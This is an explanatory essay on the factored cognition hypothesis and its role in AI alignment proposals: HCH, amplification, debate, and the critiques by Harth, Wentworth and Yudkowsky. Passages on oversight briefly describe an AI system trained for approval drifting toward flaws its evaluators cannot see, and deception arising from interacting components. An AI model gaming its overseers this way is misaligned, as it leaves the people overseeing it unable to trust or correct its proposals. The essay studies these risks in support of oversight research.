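# The factored cognition hypothesis: can hard thinking be split into short, separate steps?

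## The claim that thinking can be split into small, separate pieces

Factored cognition means doing complex thinking through many small, mostly independent tasks, each done by a worker who has little time and sees little of the whole. The factored cognition hypothesis is the claim that people or machines can do hard cognitive work this way as competently as one mind that thinks for a long time. Ought, a non-profit research organization in San Francisco, named the idea in 2018. The idea also underlies a proposal by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, for training AI systems that people can oversee even when the systems outperform them. Nobody has settled whether the hypothesis is true. Much of the dispute is about how people solve problems, and what they lose when they hand part of a problem to somebody else, rather than about computers.

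The usual introduction to this claim is a thought experiment from Ought's *Factored Cognition*. A person has 15 minutes and a computer. She can look up facts, do calculations and weigh considerations, which is enough to answer many questions. It isn't enough for a question about a field of physics she has never heard of, because she would spend the 15 minutes learning what the words mean. In the next version, she can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of herself. The copies are as capable and motivated as she is, and each has 15 minutes, but they run so fast that she sees every answer the moment she asks. Ought calls this a one-step amplification. With further steps, every copy gets 100 copies of its own, and each of those gets 100 more.

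Such a tree grows quickly. With three levels below the first person it holds

1 + 100 + 100² + 100³ = 1,010,101

workers. At 15 minutes each they put in about 252,500 hours, or some 126 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. A fourth level would bring the total to about 25 million hours. Still nobody thinks for more than 15 minutes, and in the three-level tree 99 percent of the workers sit at the bottom, three removes from a question they may never have seen. So labor is not what the tree lacks. The doubt is whether a quarter of a million hours in 15-minute slices can match what one good researcher does in a single unbroken year.

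### Inside one workspace

Each worker has a workspace for one isolated task, with a question at the top and a short time limit. She can write notes on a scratchpad, ask a subquestion, or send a reply, which ends the task. A subquestion opens a new workspace for a different worker, who has the same options. That worker's reply then appears in the first worker's workspace. The workspaces form a tree, and workers exchange only questions and answers.

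Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a technical review from March 2018, uses 351 × 5019 as its worked example. The first worker can ask for 300 × 5019, 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019 in three separate workspaces, get back 1,505,700, 250,950 and 5,019, and add them up to 1,761,669. The worker given 300 × 5019 doesn't know, or need to know, that the original problem involved 351.

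Real people take time to answer, so a worker who asks a question has to wait. If her timer stops while she waits, she can keep thinking without using up her time, and the limit means little. Ought preferred to have a new worker take over the workspace each time an answer comes back, though this loses whatever the earlier worker had understood but not written down.

In its extreme form, this makes the worker a stateless map from contexts to actions, where the context is everything she can see in the workspace and the action is one move, such as asking a particular subquestion. She has her general education but no memory of this problem. On the idealizing assumption that all workers are alike, any other worker would take the same action in the same context.

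The scheme also uses budgets and pointers to stay manageable. A budget caps the number of workers a question may use. A worker who asks a subquestion gives it part of her budget and gets back any unused part with the answer. A pointer is a reference to an object too large to fit in a message. Without pointers, nobody could ask why a character in a novel crashed the car, since the question would have to contain the novel. With a pointer, a worker can pass the novel on unopened, or open it to see the first few sentences and another pointer to the rest. (Pointers and subquestions together also make the scheme computationally universal.) The workers still have to understand a book that no single one of them has read.

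### One question through two levels

Among the tasks that Ought hoped such a system might one day handle is advice on how to invest $100,000 to achieve the most social good. CeSIA's *Task Decomposition*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety center, takes up the same example. A first worker might begin like this, with the second level filled in for only one branch:

- Which uses of $100,000 have good evidence behind them?
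- How much good would $100,000 do if it paid for malaria nets?
  - What does it cost to deliver one net to a household?
  - How many delivered nets does it take to avert one death?
  - What share of these nets would another donor have paid for anyway?
- How much good would it do as a stake in a firm that sells cheap solar lamps?
- Given these answers, which use is best?

The figures here are invented. Suppose the three workers on the second level answer that a net costs $5, that it takes 1,000 nets to avert one death, and that a quarter of these deaths would have been averted anyway. The worker above them calculates that the money buys 20,000 nets and averts 20 deaths, subtracts a quarter, and reports 15. The four workers can do this without knowing about solar lamps.

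The example works partly because the questions are well written. If the second-level worker had been asked "What does a net cost?", he might well have looked up the factory price and left out transport. Nobody would have noticed, because he never learned what the number was for. Writing these questions well takes skill, because each one must include exactly what the next person needs. The last question on the list is harder still, because it compares fifteen deaths averted with cheaper light for hundreds of families, and these are not in the same units. The worker who gets it has to make that judgment in 15 minutes or find a way to split it as well.

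The first worker also doesn't have to invent the list alone. She can first ask, "What approach should we take to question #1?", where #1 is a pointer to the original question, and then ask somebody else to carry out the approach that comes back. With a large budget, the question about approach may get a big tree of its own. This matters for the ambitious reading of the idea, because a person with 15 minutes will often split a hard question badly. It also means that the tree must be able to split up the job of choosing a good decomposition.

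### HCH and amplification

In this literature, amplification means making an agent more capable by letting it delegate subquestions to copies of itself. If the tree of subquestions has no size limit, the result is HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"). *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018; first posted in January 2016) defines it through a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh consults a copy of Hugh, who consults a copy of Hugh, and so on. Christiano offered this as the best way he knew to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", but acknowledged that it had plenty of problems.

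One problem raised in the comments is that it isn't obvious where the regress ends. The commenter Vaniver replied that if Hugh passes each question on unchanged, the result is an infinite tower that never does any work. The regress ends if Hugh answers whatever he can and splits only what he can't. For example, Hugh might see that he could prove a conjecture given lemmas A, B and C, and ask for each separately. The copy asked to prove lemma A might need three smaller lemmas, and the copy asked to prove the first of those might simply see the proof. Vaniver added that the tree could prove the same lemma thousands of times because its branches don't communicate.

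Another commenter, cousin_it, worried that the circular definition allows strange solutions, such as one where every copy returns an answer that brainwashes its reader into repeating it. Christiano agreed that HCH is not uniquely defined when the chain of questions never ends, and that ruling out the bad cases would take extra work.

The same commenter then asked for the hardest problem that a limited version could solve, with ten levels, ten queries per person and one day of thinking each. That is 1,111,111,111 person-days, or about three million years. Christiano guessed that it was roughly enough to go from no calculus to general relativity, at least with pointers, and said that most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that one day isn't enough even to get fluent in calculus, and asked him to describe a typical day for someone inside the tree. Nobody in the thread did. The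 exchange is representative of the whole dispute, in that the total thinking time is enormous but it is very hard to say what any one person would do with their day.

### What the scheme is for

The reason to split thinking into small pieces comes from machine learning. A program can learn Go because there are records of human games and a clear definition of winning. Most deliberation happens in people's heads and leaves no record, and there may be no agreed way to score the answer to an open-ended question. Ought wrote that the only concrete way it knew to turn thinking into training data was to have people deliberate through explicit actions in narrow contexts, and to record them. Each context then contains all the information about the specific problem that the person had, so a model that learns to imitate her works from the same information.

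Christiano's proposal, iterated distillation and amplification, builds on this. It starts with a model that imitates one person's answers to short questions. The person then answers harder questions with, say, 100 copies of that model as assistants (the amplification step). Next, developers train a new model to directly give the answers that the person and her assistants reached together (the distillation step). The new model replaces the old assistants, and the cycle repeats. After three rounds, a person with 100 assistants approximates the tree of 1,010,101 workspaces, though each question has taken only one person and 100 calls to a model. The method depends on faithful training and on the tree being worth imitating, and the second condition is the factored cognition hypothesis.

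The other attraction is oversight. If a system reaches its conclusions through small steps that people wrote or would endorse, somebody could have read the steps behind a bad conclusion and objected to them. This is an advantage over a system that simply produces a plan, but it has limits. Distillation copies the tree's answers and not its individual steps, so in practice people can read only the top level of the tree, and the lower levels exist only as a model's trained behavior. Errors also accumulate: if one worker in a thousand slips, the million-workspace tree contains about a thousand wrong answers. Ought also raised the possibility that every step might look fine on its own while the whole went wrong, without anyone being in a position to see it. It suggested letting workers ask questions about the tree itself, but conceded that reasoning about so large an object in small pieces might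 be as hard as the original problem.

### From Christiano's posts to Elicit

Ought set out to test the hypothesis with experiments. Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former Stanford researcher, founded the organization to "leverage machine learning to help people think," and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, recommended $525,000 for it when it was new. In July of its first year on the project, Ought (2018) reported that it had built two software prototypes, Mosaic and Patchwork, but had run no serious experiments. In its informal trials, one person filled in every workspace and remembered the whole tree, so the trials couldn't show how much harder the work becomes when workers are isolated. Ought planned a test with about five participants to get some evidence on that with little effort. By mid-2019, its experiments had moved from splitting up the search for an answer to splitting up the evaluation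 of experts' answers.

Later work used language models as the workers. In September 2022 Ought released the *Factored Cognition Primer*, a tutorial on writing programs that divide a question among many calls to a model such as GPT-3. A fixed recipe can split the question, and the model can fill in the pieces. The primer's *Factored Cognition* chapter places AI systems on a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based. Process-based systems follow a decomposition that people can understand, and people supervise the individual steps. Developers optimize outcome-based systems end to end and supervise only the final result.

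A year later Ought (2023) announced that it had sold its intellectual property to Elicit, a company built around Ought's AI research assistant of the same name, and that most of its staff had moved there. Elicit reported $9 million in seed funding and more than 200,000 researchers using the product every month. Ought's board, which included Christiano, expected the organization to do very little for the next few years, though it might resume activities if Elicit returned a profit. Ought did not say in the announcement whether it thought the factored cognition hypothesis was correct.

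Developers train today's leading AI systems largely on outcomes. These systems mostly reason at length in one context, with access to their earlier steps, instead of splitting the work into small, separate pieces.

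## Stronger and weaker versions of the hypothesis

The name "factored cognition hypothesis" covers several claims, and evidence against one of them may leave another untouched. They differ on at least five points:

- Does the claim cover all questions, or only enough of them for some purpose, such as overseeing an AI system?
- Does it say only that a good decomposition exists, or also that the workers can find it?
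- Do the workers produce answers, or do they check answers that somebody else proposes?
- Can the tree be of any size, or does somebody have to be able to afford it?
- Does each worker have minutes, a day, or longer?

The hypothesis only has content when each worker's time limit is much shorter than the time one person would need to answer the question. If each worker had a year, a question that takes one researcher a year would need no splitting, and the hypothesis would be trivially true of it. HCH is therefore a family of schemes, which differ in who the person is, how long each copy has, and what kind of messages the copies can exchange.

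Rafael Harth tried to separate some of these claims mathematically in a series of essays. In *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition*, Harth (2020) described Ought's work as mainly empirical and his own as a study of the problem through mathematics and epistemic rationality. As far as he knew, the two had virtually no overlap. His main result is that there are at least two factored cognition hypotheses, because people have proposed two different ways of using a tree.

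### Explanations and debate trees

One way is HCH, where workers start from a question and build the tree as they go. The other is debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge who picks the winner. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Beth Barnes, who had worked on debate, said it was closely related to Christiano's amplification proposal and that both were based on an implicit tree of questions and answers. In a debate, though, the debaters already know the subject, and the judge looks at only a small part of the tree.

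Harth's basic object is the explanation of a statement s, which is a list of statements s₁, …, sₙ plus the statement "s₁ to sₙ together imply s." Because the list includes the implication, anyone who rejects s has to reject something on the list. A debate tree starts with an answer and its explanation, followed by explanations of the statements in that explanation, and so on until a judge can verify every statement at the ends of the branches (the leaves).

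Take the claim that 4,294,967,297 is not a prime number. A small tree for it looks like this:

- 4,294,967,297 is not prime.
  - 641 × 6,700,417 = 4,294,967,297.
    - 600 × 6,700,417 = 4,020,250,200.
    - 40 × 6,700,417 = 268,016,680.
    - 1 × 6,700,417 = 6,700,417.
    - These three products add up to 4,294,967,297.
    - Since 641 = 600 + 40 + 1, the four statements above imply the multiplication.
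  - 641 and 6,700,417 are both whole numbers greater than 1.
  - No prime is the product of two whole numbers greater than 1, so the multiplication and the statement above imply the claim.

In Harth's idealized version of debate, the first debater gives an answer with an explanation. The second debater points to any one statement in it, and the first has to explain that statement in turn or stop there. The judge sees where they stopped and asks herself whether she can confidently verify that last statement. If she can't, the first debater loses. Here the second debater might doubt the multiplication and then the second product, which leaves the judge to check 40 × 6,700,417. She doesn't have to know that the argument was about primes. (Real arguments are rarely this tidy, because a late step often uses terms that an earlier step defined. Harth's model sets that problem aside.)

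Harth specifies which questions this can settle by giving each statement s a difficulty d(s), scaled so that the judge can verify s on her own exactly when d(s) ≤ 1. These statements form the set D₀. D₁ contains all of D₀ and every statement with an explanation made up entirely of statements in D₀. D₂ adds every statement with an explanation made up entirely of statements in D₁, and so on. If the judge can multiply by 600 or by 40 but not by 641, the multiplication above is in D₁ and the claim about primes is in D₂.

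Harth proves that ideal debate can settle a question exactly when its correct answer is in one of these sets. The proof is by induction on tree depth. If every statement in an explanation has a tree of depth k or less, attaching those trees beneath the statement being explained gives a tree of depth k + 1 or less. Conversely, removing the top of a tree of depth k + 1 leaves the smaller trees. The theorem assumes that the first debater is honest and that both debaters can search all possible explanations. With weaker debaters, the first might miss the best explanation and the second might fail to point to the worst step.

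His Ideal Debate hypothesis, for a set of questions Q, then says that for the correct answer to every question in Q,

min over debate trees T of [max over leaves s of T of d(s)] ≤ 1.

The first debater chooses the tree whose hardest leaf is as easy as possible. The second debater goes straight to that leaf, and the judge can still verify it.

If Q contains every question that has a true answer, the hypothesis is false. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, gave the example of what Plato ate for lunch two days before he met Socrates. No evidence of the meal survives, so no argument of any length can establish the correct answer, which therefore has no tree. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that the answer to hope for is that nobody can tell from the available information. That seems right, but it changes the hypothesis to cover answers that the evidence justifies instead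 of answers that are true. Even this version doesn't rule out convincing trees for false answers, so it is not enough to make debate trustworthy.

### Why the workers also have to find the tree

The HCH hypothesis is that HCH returns the correct answer to every question in Q. Harth tried to put this in the same mathematical terms and gave up, because the result depends on what a person would think to ask before she understands the question. He compares the debater to a professor who chooses the clearest demonstration of something she already knows, and the worker in HCH to a student still trying to work it out. He argues that if every worker had an oracle that told her the right decomposition, HCH would be almost the same as ideal debate. Without the oracle, the workers may never find a tree that proves the answer, even if one exists.

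The number in the example, 2³² + 1, shows how large the gap can be. Pierre de Fermat believed in the 17th century that it was prime, and Leonhard Euler found the factor 641 in 1732. Anyone who could multiply could have checked that factor in the decades between, if someone had told them what it was.

A tree of workers could have solved this problem easily. Since the factor 641 is the 116th prime, the first worker could ask 116 others to try one prime each. But this only works because she knows what to look for and the list is short. Harth's own example is the proof that there are infinitely many primes, where a good subquestion is whether, given any finite list of primes, you can construct a prime that isn't on it. (You can, by multiplying them all together, adding 1, and taking any prime factor of the result.) The question is obvious to somebody who knows the proof, but many people who don't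 know it would never think to ask it.

In an exercise that accompanies the essays, Harth asks when a worker who looks at 100 randomly chosen explanations is likely to miss the one she needs. If only one in a million is simple enough to use, her chance of seeing it is 1 in 10,000. She could instead have 10,000 workers each look at a different hundred, and one of them would find it. This is feasible if the workers can recognize a good explanation on sight. If they can't tell until other workers have tried to explain its parts, the searches multiply, and five levels with a million candidates each give 10³⁰ combinations.

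The difference between a debate tree that exists and one that workers can find hardly matters if the tree of workers is unlimited. If a finite debate tree exists and the workers never accept a bad step, they will eventually find it by trying everything. So the difference is mostly in how much work the search takes, along with the risk that a huge search turns up something false and persuasive first.

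Harth rules out brute force, because a model can imitate the answers of an enormous tree only if there is a way to compute them with less work than the tree does. Shah isn't convinced that brute force should be ruled out. If each agent can ask two subquestions, 99 rounds of amplification and distillation approximate a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 workers, or about 10³⁰. He thinks reasoning on this scale needn't look anything like a single person's reasoning.

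His count assumes near-perfect distillation. A tree of that size could also try every key of a cipher with a 100-bit key, so a perfectly distilled model would break any such cipher almost instantly. We shouldn't expect training to produce such a model. Harth's restriction seems justified for searches with no shortcut, where the number of workers in the imaginary tree is a poor guide to what a trained model could do. Shah's optimism is more reasonable when the workers' search has some structure that a model can learn.

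Harth put the chance that ideal debate works at about 60 percent. He tentatively thought HCH would not be superintelligent, mainly because people find better questions as they learn more about a problem. So someone could accept the hypothesis about checking answers and reject the one about producing them without contradiction.

### How many questions have to split

Christiano's scheme only requires that certain questions, such as "How good is the AI's proposed action?", can be split into subquestions of manageable size. Shah also accepts a weaker version, in which a large team of copies of a non-expert could together be as capable as an expert, even if a tree can't match one person thinking for a very long time.

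These requirements are more demanding than they sound, because the proposed action could be a drug trial, a chip design or a change in monetary policy. To judge it, the workers have to answer hard questions about medicine, engineering or economics. On AXRP, Barnes described an even broader goal: an overseer who knows everything the model knows. For a tree of workers to be that overseer, it has to be able to work out nearly anything a capable model could learn.

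John Wentworth, an alignment researcher and a harsh critic of the idea, accepts that some problems split well. He gives production lines as an example, and he is more optimistic about mathematics than about anything that touches the real world. But he argues that using decomposition as the main strategy for alignment requires splitting every subproblem, and every subproblem of those, and that "it only takes one non-human-factorable subproblem to mess it all up." Elsewhere he sets a weaker requirement, that people can factor the large majority of real-world cognitive problems.

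The first version is appealing because small chances of failure add up when every subproblem is indispensable. Suppose a project has 1,000 indispensable subproblems, and people have an independent 99 percent chance of being able to factor each one. The chance that they can factor all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. But if there are three independent ways around each subproblem, each with the same 99 percent chance of working, the project succeeds 99.9 percent of the time. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on whether the subproblems are indispensable and whether the alternatives fail for the same reason.

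Often a subproblem isn't indispensable. First, somebody may be able to answer a question that nobody can split. Every tree ends in such questions, and they only cause trouble if they are too hard for one worker in the time she has. Second, a rough answer may be enough. In the earlier example of malaria nets, $100,000 averted 20 deaths before the workers subtracted those that other donors would have averted anyway. If nobody can work out that share, a worker might still be confident that it is between zero and a half. The money then averts between 10 and 20 deaths, which is enough to choose the nets if the best alternative averts five. If the best alternative averts 15, the workers need another way to compare the two.

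So one unfactorable subproblem ruins the whole only if every route to the answer passes through it, no worker can answer it directly, and no estimate is precise enough to decide the matter. Wentworth might reply that such bottlenecks are normal in alignment, since different routes tend to lead back to the same few hard questions. There is also reason to worry more about oversight than about charity. Malaria nets don't change in response to how people evaluate them, but a system trained to get its proposals approved may drift toward proposals whose flaws lie where the evaluation is weakest. An overseer can safely refuse to approve anything she can't evaluate, but if she does so often, the system isn't much use. Wentworth's milder claim, that most problems have to factor, is therefore much easier to defend than the claim that a single exception is fatal.

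### Neighboring ideas

It is easy to mistake more familiar practices for evidence that the hypothesis is true.

Ordinary division of labor splits up work without keeping each worker's context small. Two accountants auditing a company may each take half of its subsidiaries, but they spend months on the job, remember what they saw in the first week, and talk to each other. A successful audit shows that two people with a lot of context can share a task. For it to count as factored cognition, a new accountant would have to take over every 15 minutes and read only the question she is given.

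Modular design divides a product into separate parts. A carmaker can fix the size, voltage and connectors of a battery and leave the rest to a supplier. The supplier's engineers don't need to know how the brakes work, but they may think about the battery for three years, and nobody has shown that this thinking can also be divided into separate parts.

Crowdsourcing uses many people with little context. The University of Maryland lecture slides *Crowdsourcing* recommend it for a short, simple task that needs scaling up, such as labeling a sentence as positive or negative. A hundred thousand labels make a useful dataset, but each label is easy to produce, and no worker needs another worker's answer. Factored cognition is supposed to combine such small pieces of work into the answer to a question that none of the workers could answer alone.

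Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers, also produces small steps. If a model multiplies 351 by 5019 this way, it still has the original question and every partial product in its context when it does the final addition. In Ought's version of the same multiplication, each partial product came from a worker who knew nothing else about the problem. The two methods give the same answer on multiplication, but they could give different answers on a question where the second step depends on a detail of the first that nobody passed on.

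### What would count against each version

Small experiments can refute only some versions of the hypothesis. Harth predicted, with 85 percent confidence, that Ought would not demonstrate anything like solving the hardest exercise in a textbook using people new to the material who each had at most 30 minutes. He allowed Ought a generous form of HCH, in which a worker can go back to the same helper repeatedly and refer one helper to another. Shah agreed that a small number of people probably wouldn't manage it without additional tricks, but still thought amplification could work with far larger trees. His position is coherent, but it makes the version he believes in very hard to test with people.

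| Version | What it claims | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Every true answer has a tree | A judge could verify every leaf of some tree for any true answer | A true answer that no available evidence supports; Plato's lunch is enough |
| Every justified answer has a tree | The same, for answers that the evidence supports | A justified answer for which every tree has a leaf that is too hard for the judge |
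| Workers can find the tree, at any cost | An unlimited HCH returns the right answer | A question that has a good tree, but on which HCH never finishes or settles on a wrong answer |
| Workers can find the tree affordably | A tree that somebody can run, or train a model to imitate, returns the right answer | Questions on which the necessary search outgrows any realistic budget and no shortcut exists |
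| Workers can check answers | Workers with little context can tell good answers from bad ones that others propose | Bad answers that keep passing even when a capable opponent can point to their weakest step |
| Enough questions split for oversight | Workers can judge the actions that an AI system proposes | A common kind of action whose value depends on a bottleneck that workers can't split, answer directly or estimate closely enough |
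| Minutes are enough | Workers with about 15 minutes each can match one person who thinks for a long time | Tasks that fail with 15-minute workers however many there are, but succeed when each has a day |
| A day is enough | The same, for workers with a day each | Tasks that one person can do in a year, but that no number of one-day workers can do |

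## The argument that short steps can carry out any computation

The most general argument for the hypothesis comes from the theory of computation. It doesn't depend on what a question is about:

1. Tiny steps, each using only a little information, can carry out any computation.
2. A tree of workers who each see little and work briefly can perform such steps.
3. Thinking is a computation.
4. Therefore such a tree can do whatever thinking does.

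If the argument works, it applies whether each worker has a day, 15 minutes or 15 seconds, as long as the tree can be any size. That it applies so broadly is already a reason to be a little suspicious of it.

### Turing's clerk

In *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), the British mathematician Alan Turing analyzed how a clerk computes a number on paper. The clerk works on a strip of paper divided into squares, each holding at most one symbol. Turing assumed that the clerk can take in only a limited number of squares at once. He also assumed that the clerk has finitely many states of mind, since with infinitely many, some would be so alike that the clerk would confuse them. In one move the clerk can change a symbol or look at a nearby square, and his state of mind may change too. The symbols he sees and his current state of mind determine the move.

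These limits slow the clerk down without reducing what he can compute, because he can write down what he can't take in at once. Turing's example is a very long paper that refers back to Theorem 157767733443477. A reader can't recognize that number at a glance but can compare it with another number digit by digit, ticking off the digits in pencil.

Turing then found a way to do without the state of mind. The clerk can stop, forget everything and resume later if he leaves a note explaining how to continue. Turing imagined a clerk who does this after every step, so each note must contain instructions for taking one step and writing the next note. The notes and the strip of paper then hold the whole state of the computation, and a different clerk could take over after any step. This is very close to Ought's workspace, which came 82 years later.

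Turing admitted that his arguments ultimately rested on intuition. But nobody has since found a step-by-step method that his machines can't carry out, so the claim that tiny steps are enough for any computation is about as secure as such a claim can be.

### From arithmetic to an interpreter

The claim about trees needs workers who can do with questions and pointers what the clerk does with his paper. In a talk for Ought in May 2018, Stuhlmüller built up to this from simple examples. The easiest is multiplication. The earlier split of 351 × 5019 broke up only the first number, but workers can break up both. Suppose they know their times tables up to nine and can add, and the question is 47 × 36. The first worker splits each number into tens and units. She asks for 4 × 3, 4 × 6, 7 × 3 and 7 × 6 in four workspaces, gets back 12, 24, 21 and 42, and calculates

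12 × 100 + (24 + 21) × 10 + 42 = 1,692.

The same method works for numbers far too long for anyone to read. A number with 2²⁰ digits (about a million) can be written as two pointers, one to its left half and one to its right half, with each half built the same way. The worker at the top never sees a digit. She asks for the four products of the halves and then asks other workers to add them up. After 20 rounds of halving, every number has one digit, and there are 4²⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) one-digit multiplications, not counting the additions.

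Summing a list works in a similar way. Each list consists of its first number and a pointer to the rest. A worker who has to sum 7, 12 and 5 sees only the 7 and a pointer. She asks for the sum of whatever the pointer leads to, and adds 7 to the reply. The next worker does the same with 12, and the one after that with 5. The last worker finds an empty list and replies 0, so the replies are, in order, 0, 5, 17 and 24. Programmers sum lists like this in languages such as Lisp. Workers could also apply another operation to every item on a list without knowing what the list contains or what the operation is for.

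The general case is an interpreter, a program that reads another program and carries it out. Stuhlmüller's model was the one in *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs*, a well-known textbook. In a simplified version, each worker gets a pointer to a piece of the program and a pointer to a table with the current values of its variables. She follows five rules:

- If the piece is a number, reply with that number.
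- If it is a variable, look up its value in the table.
- If it is an operation such as addition, ask for the value of each part and combine the replies.
- If it is a choice ("if A, then B, otherwise C"), ask about A first, and then for the value of either B or C.
- If it calls a procedure, make a new table containing the procedure's inputs, and ask for the value of the procedure's text using that table.

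Say the piece is (x + 2) × 3 and the table gives x as 5. The first worker sees a multiplication and asks for the values of x + 2 and 3. The worker with x + 2 asks for the values of both parts, gets 5 and 2, and replies 7. The first worker then multiplies 7 by 3 and replies 21. The workers follow the same rules if the program plays chess or forecasts the weather. A programmer can write any algorithm in such a language, so the workers can run any algorithm. However, a program in which each step has to wait for the one before it will run slowly however many workers there are.

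### Where the argument stops

Turing's analysis doesn't establish the remaining claim, that thinking is a computation. According to *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, he argued that his machines cover anything a person can do "when carrying out a definite method." Somebody doing long division has a definite method, but a mathematician who stares at a problem hoping to notice something may not have one, or at least can't tell anyone what it is. Turing described a sequence of 0s and 1s that no machine can compute in full. For all he knew, people could still work out any given number of its digits, but from time to time they would need "an essentially new method" to go further. His analysis doesn't explain how they would find one, because it starts with a clerk who already has instructions.

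A better defense of the claim is that the brain is a physical system, so if a computer could simulate it closely enough, some program would give the same answers as a person who thinks for a year. If such a program exists, the workers could run it with the five rules above, but somebody would have to give it to them. Stuhlmüller acknowledged this in his talk for Ought. He said that if a tree can't solve a problem, it's because it can't "come up with the program by composing short-term tasks," not because it can't run the right program.

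This is a large concession, because coming up with the program is most of what makes hard thinking hard. The argument also proves too much. It doesn't require the workers to be intelligent, so it applies equally to ten-year-olds who can only follow the five rules. We wouldn't expect even thousands of them to discover general relativity unless someone gave them a program that does it.

The workers could try every program in order of length, but there are more 300-bit programs (about 38 characters of text) than atoms in the observable universe. They would also have to recognize the right one.

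Executing a method, understanding it and inventing it are different abilities, as long multiplication shows. A child who can execute the method gets 1,692 for 47 × 36. If she also understands it, she can see that 16,920 must be wrong, because 50 × 40 is only 2,000. To invent it, she would have to work it out from repeated addition, without knowing that a shorter way exists. The universality argument shows that a tree can execute a method, but for the hypothesis to be true, a tree must also be able to invent one.

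In one of Stuhlmüller's examples, workers have to judge whether one sentence contradicts another in a language that none of them knows. They can't rely on their feel for the language, so they have to compute the meaning of each sentence from the meanings of its parts, considering every pair of phrases, which takes a huge number of steps. He said that getting the decomposition right is substantially harder than the task itself. There is also "a bit of a sleight of hand" in the choice of examples, according to a comment under the published talk, evidently by Stuhlmüller. Most of the examples show how to split up one particular problem. To do far more than its workers can, a tree would need general algorithms for learning and for reasoning with concepts, which seem harder to get right.

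### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

If somebody does give the workers a program for hard thinking, the workers might get good answers without having any say in them.

This worry borrows from a thought experiment in the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he returns answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding a word. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Some of his critics replied that the whole system, including the rules and the scratch paper, understands Chinese even if the man doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorize all of it and work outside the room, and he still wouldn't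 understand Chinese.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* recounts an older version, a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich in which 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to their neighbors for four hours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian.

Searle's conclusion does little to threaten the factored cognition hypothesis, because the hypothesis is about competence and Searle grants that the room's answers are perfect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an alignment researcher, even thinks the room as a whole can understand Chinese, but the position of the man inside bothers him. If someone asks in Chinese what the room would like for dinner, the answer depends on the program. The man may hate fish and still order it, because he doesn't know which symbols mean fish, or that anyone is asking about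 food.

Yudkowsky arrived at this picture by pressing Christiano on what the tree would look like with real people in it. By Yudkowsky's account, Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass around other people's phone numbers, while nobody has any concept of the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy." People can only apply their decency to what they understand, which undermines the hope that a tree of decent people would do decent things. If a thousand kind people run an interpreter, their kindness has no influence on whether the program designs a vaccine or a poison. Yudkowsky adds that letting them break the rules when they see fit wouldn't help, since they couldn't tell when they should.

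If the workers do understand what they are doing, Christiano has to explain how they jointly come to understand things that none of them could learn in a day, such as how to invent Hessian-free optimization, the method for training neural networks that Yudkowsky used as his test case. If they don't, the tree may be competent, but its workers' values no longer govern it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, makes a related point about neural networks. It would be a very bad idea to conclude that a network can't be deceptive because no single neuron can, because deception, like all cognition, depends on how the components interact.

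Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole and said his argument had never assumed it. In his view, systems go wrong because of specific optimization pressures inside them. He wants to build weak agents without such pressures, combine them in ways that add capability without introducing any, and repeat. A worker could still ask "What are the main side effects of this drug?", which simply tells her something she didn't know. But this approach rules out requests like "Try a billion molecules and return the one that reviewers like best." That also makes her more capable, but the molecule she gets back may be good at pleasing reviewers and at nothing else. Christiano accepted that well-meaning workers could set off harmful searches, and that amplification would then have failed. He thought the two of them really disagreed about "the decomposability of cognitive work," and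 he hoped to settle this with simple test tasks on which they expected different results.

That diagnosis seems right, and it makes the universality argument nearly useless to Christiano. An interpreter will run any program, including one that searches for something terrible. He needs a decomposition whose steps make sense to the people who take them, and the argument gives no reason to think that every hard question has one.

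### Asking how to split the question

Workers who aren't given a program may be able to work one out inside the tree by asking meta-questions such as "What approach should we take?" They can also ask how best to look for an approach, and so on to still higher-level questions. Stuhlmüller said that meta-reasoning was in some ways the most important of his examples.

For example, 116 workers could factor Fermat's number 2³² + 1 by trying one prime each. If the first worker asks the meta-question of which primes are worth trying, she may learn that every prime factor of this number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 64. Only five of the 116 primes do (193, 257, 449, 577 and 641), so five workers are enough. However, proving the rule that answers the meta-question takes far more mathematics than dividing by 116 primes.

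If a worker needs an approach before she can answer any question, and choosing an approach is itself such a question, she can never start. She escapes this regress if somebody at some level can do something useful without further instructions, and somebody usually can. Anyone can suggest trying a smaller case or looking up how people solved similar problems. But advice that applies to every subject tends to be weak. "Try a smaller case" doesn't help much if she can't tell which smaller cases resemble the original, and she has to understand the problem to tell.

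Moving to a higher level doesn't bring in better judges either. Yudkowsky imagined a Go-playing network whose moves improve the longer it runs, but only up to a limit. Developers could train a second network to produce directly the moves the first reaches after 100 rounds, then run the second for longer. They would reach the limit sooner but never get past it, because nothing in this training checks whether the moves win games. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as she likes. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expects even people with little time to converge eventually on good enough answers to the questions we face.

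Meta-questions are therefore most promising when workers can test an approach. For example, they can time two factoring methods on small numbers and keep the faster one. If nobody can tell which approach is better, an extra level of meta-questions only adds another opinion.

### Trees too large to run

Many of these trees would need impractically many workers. Suppose the workers have to estimate how likely a patient is to have some disease, given her symptoms. They could list every possible combination of facts about a patient with its probability, cross out the combinations that don't fit her symptoms, and rescale the rest to add up to 1. This method is correct by definition, but with 50 yes-or-no facts there are 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 quadrillion.

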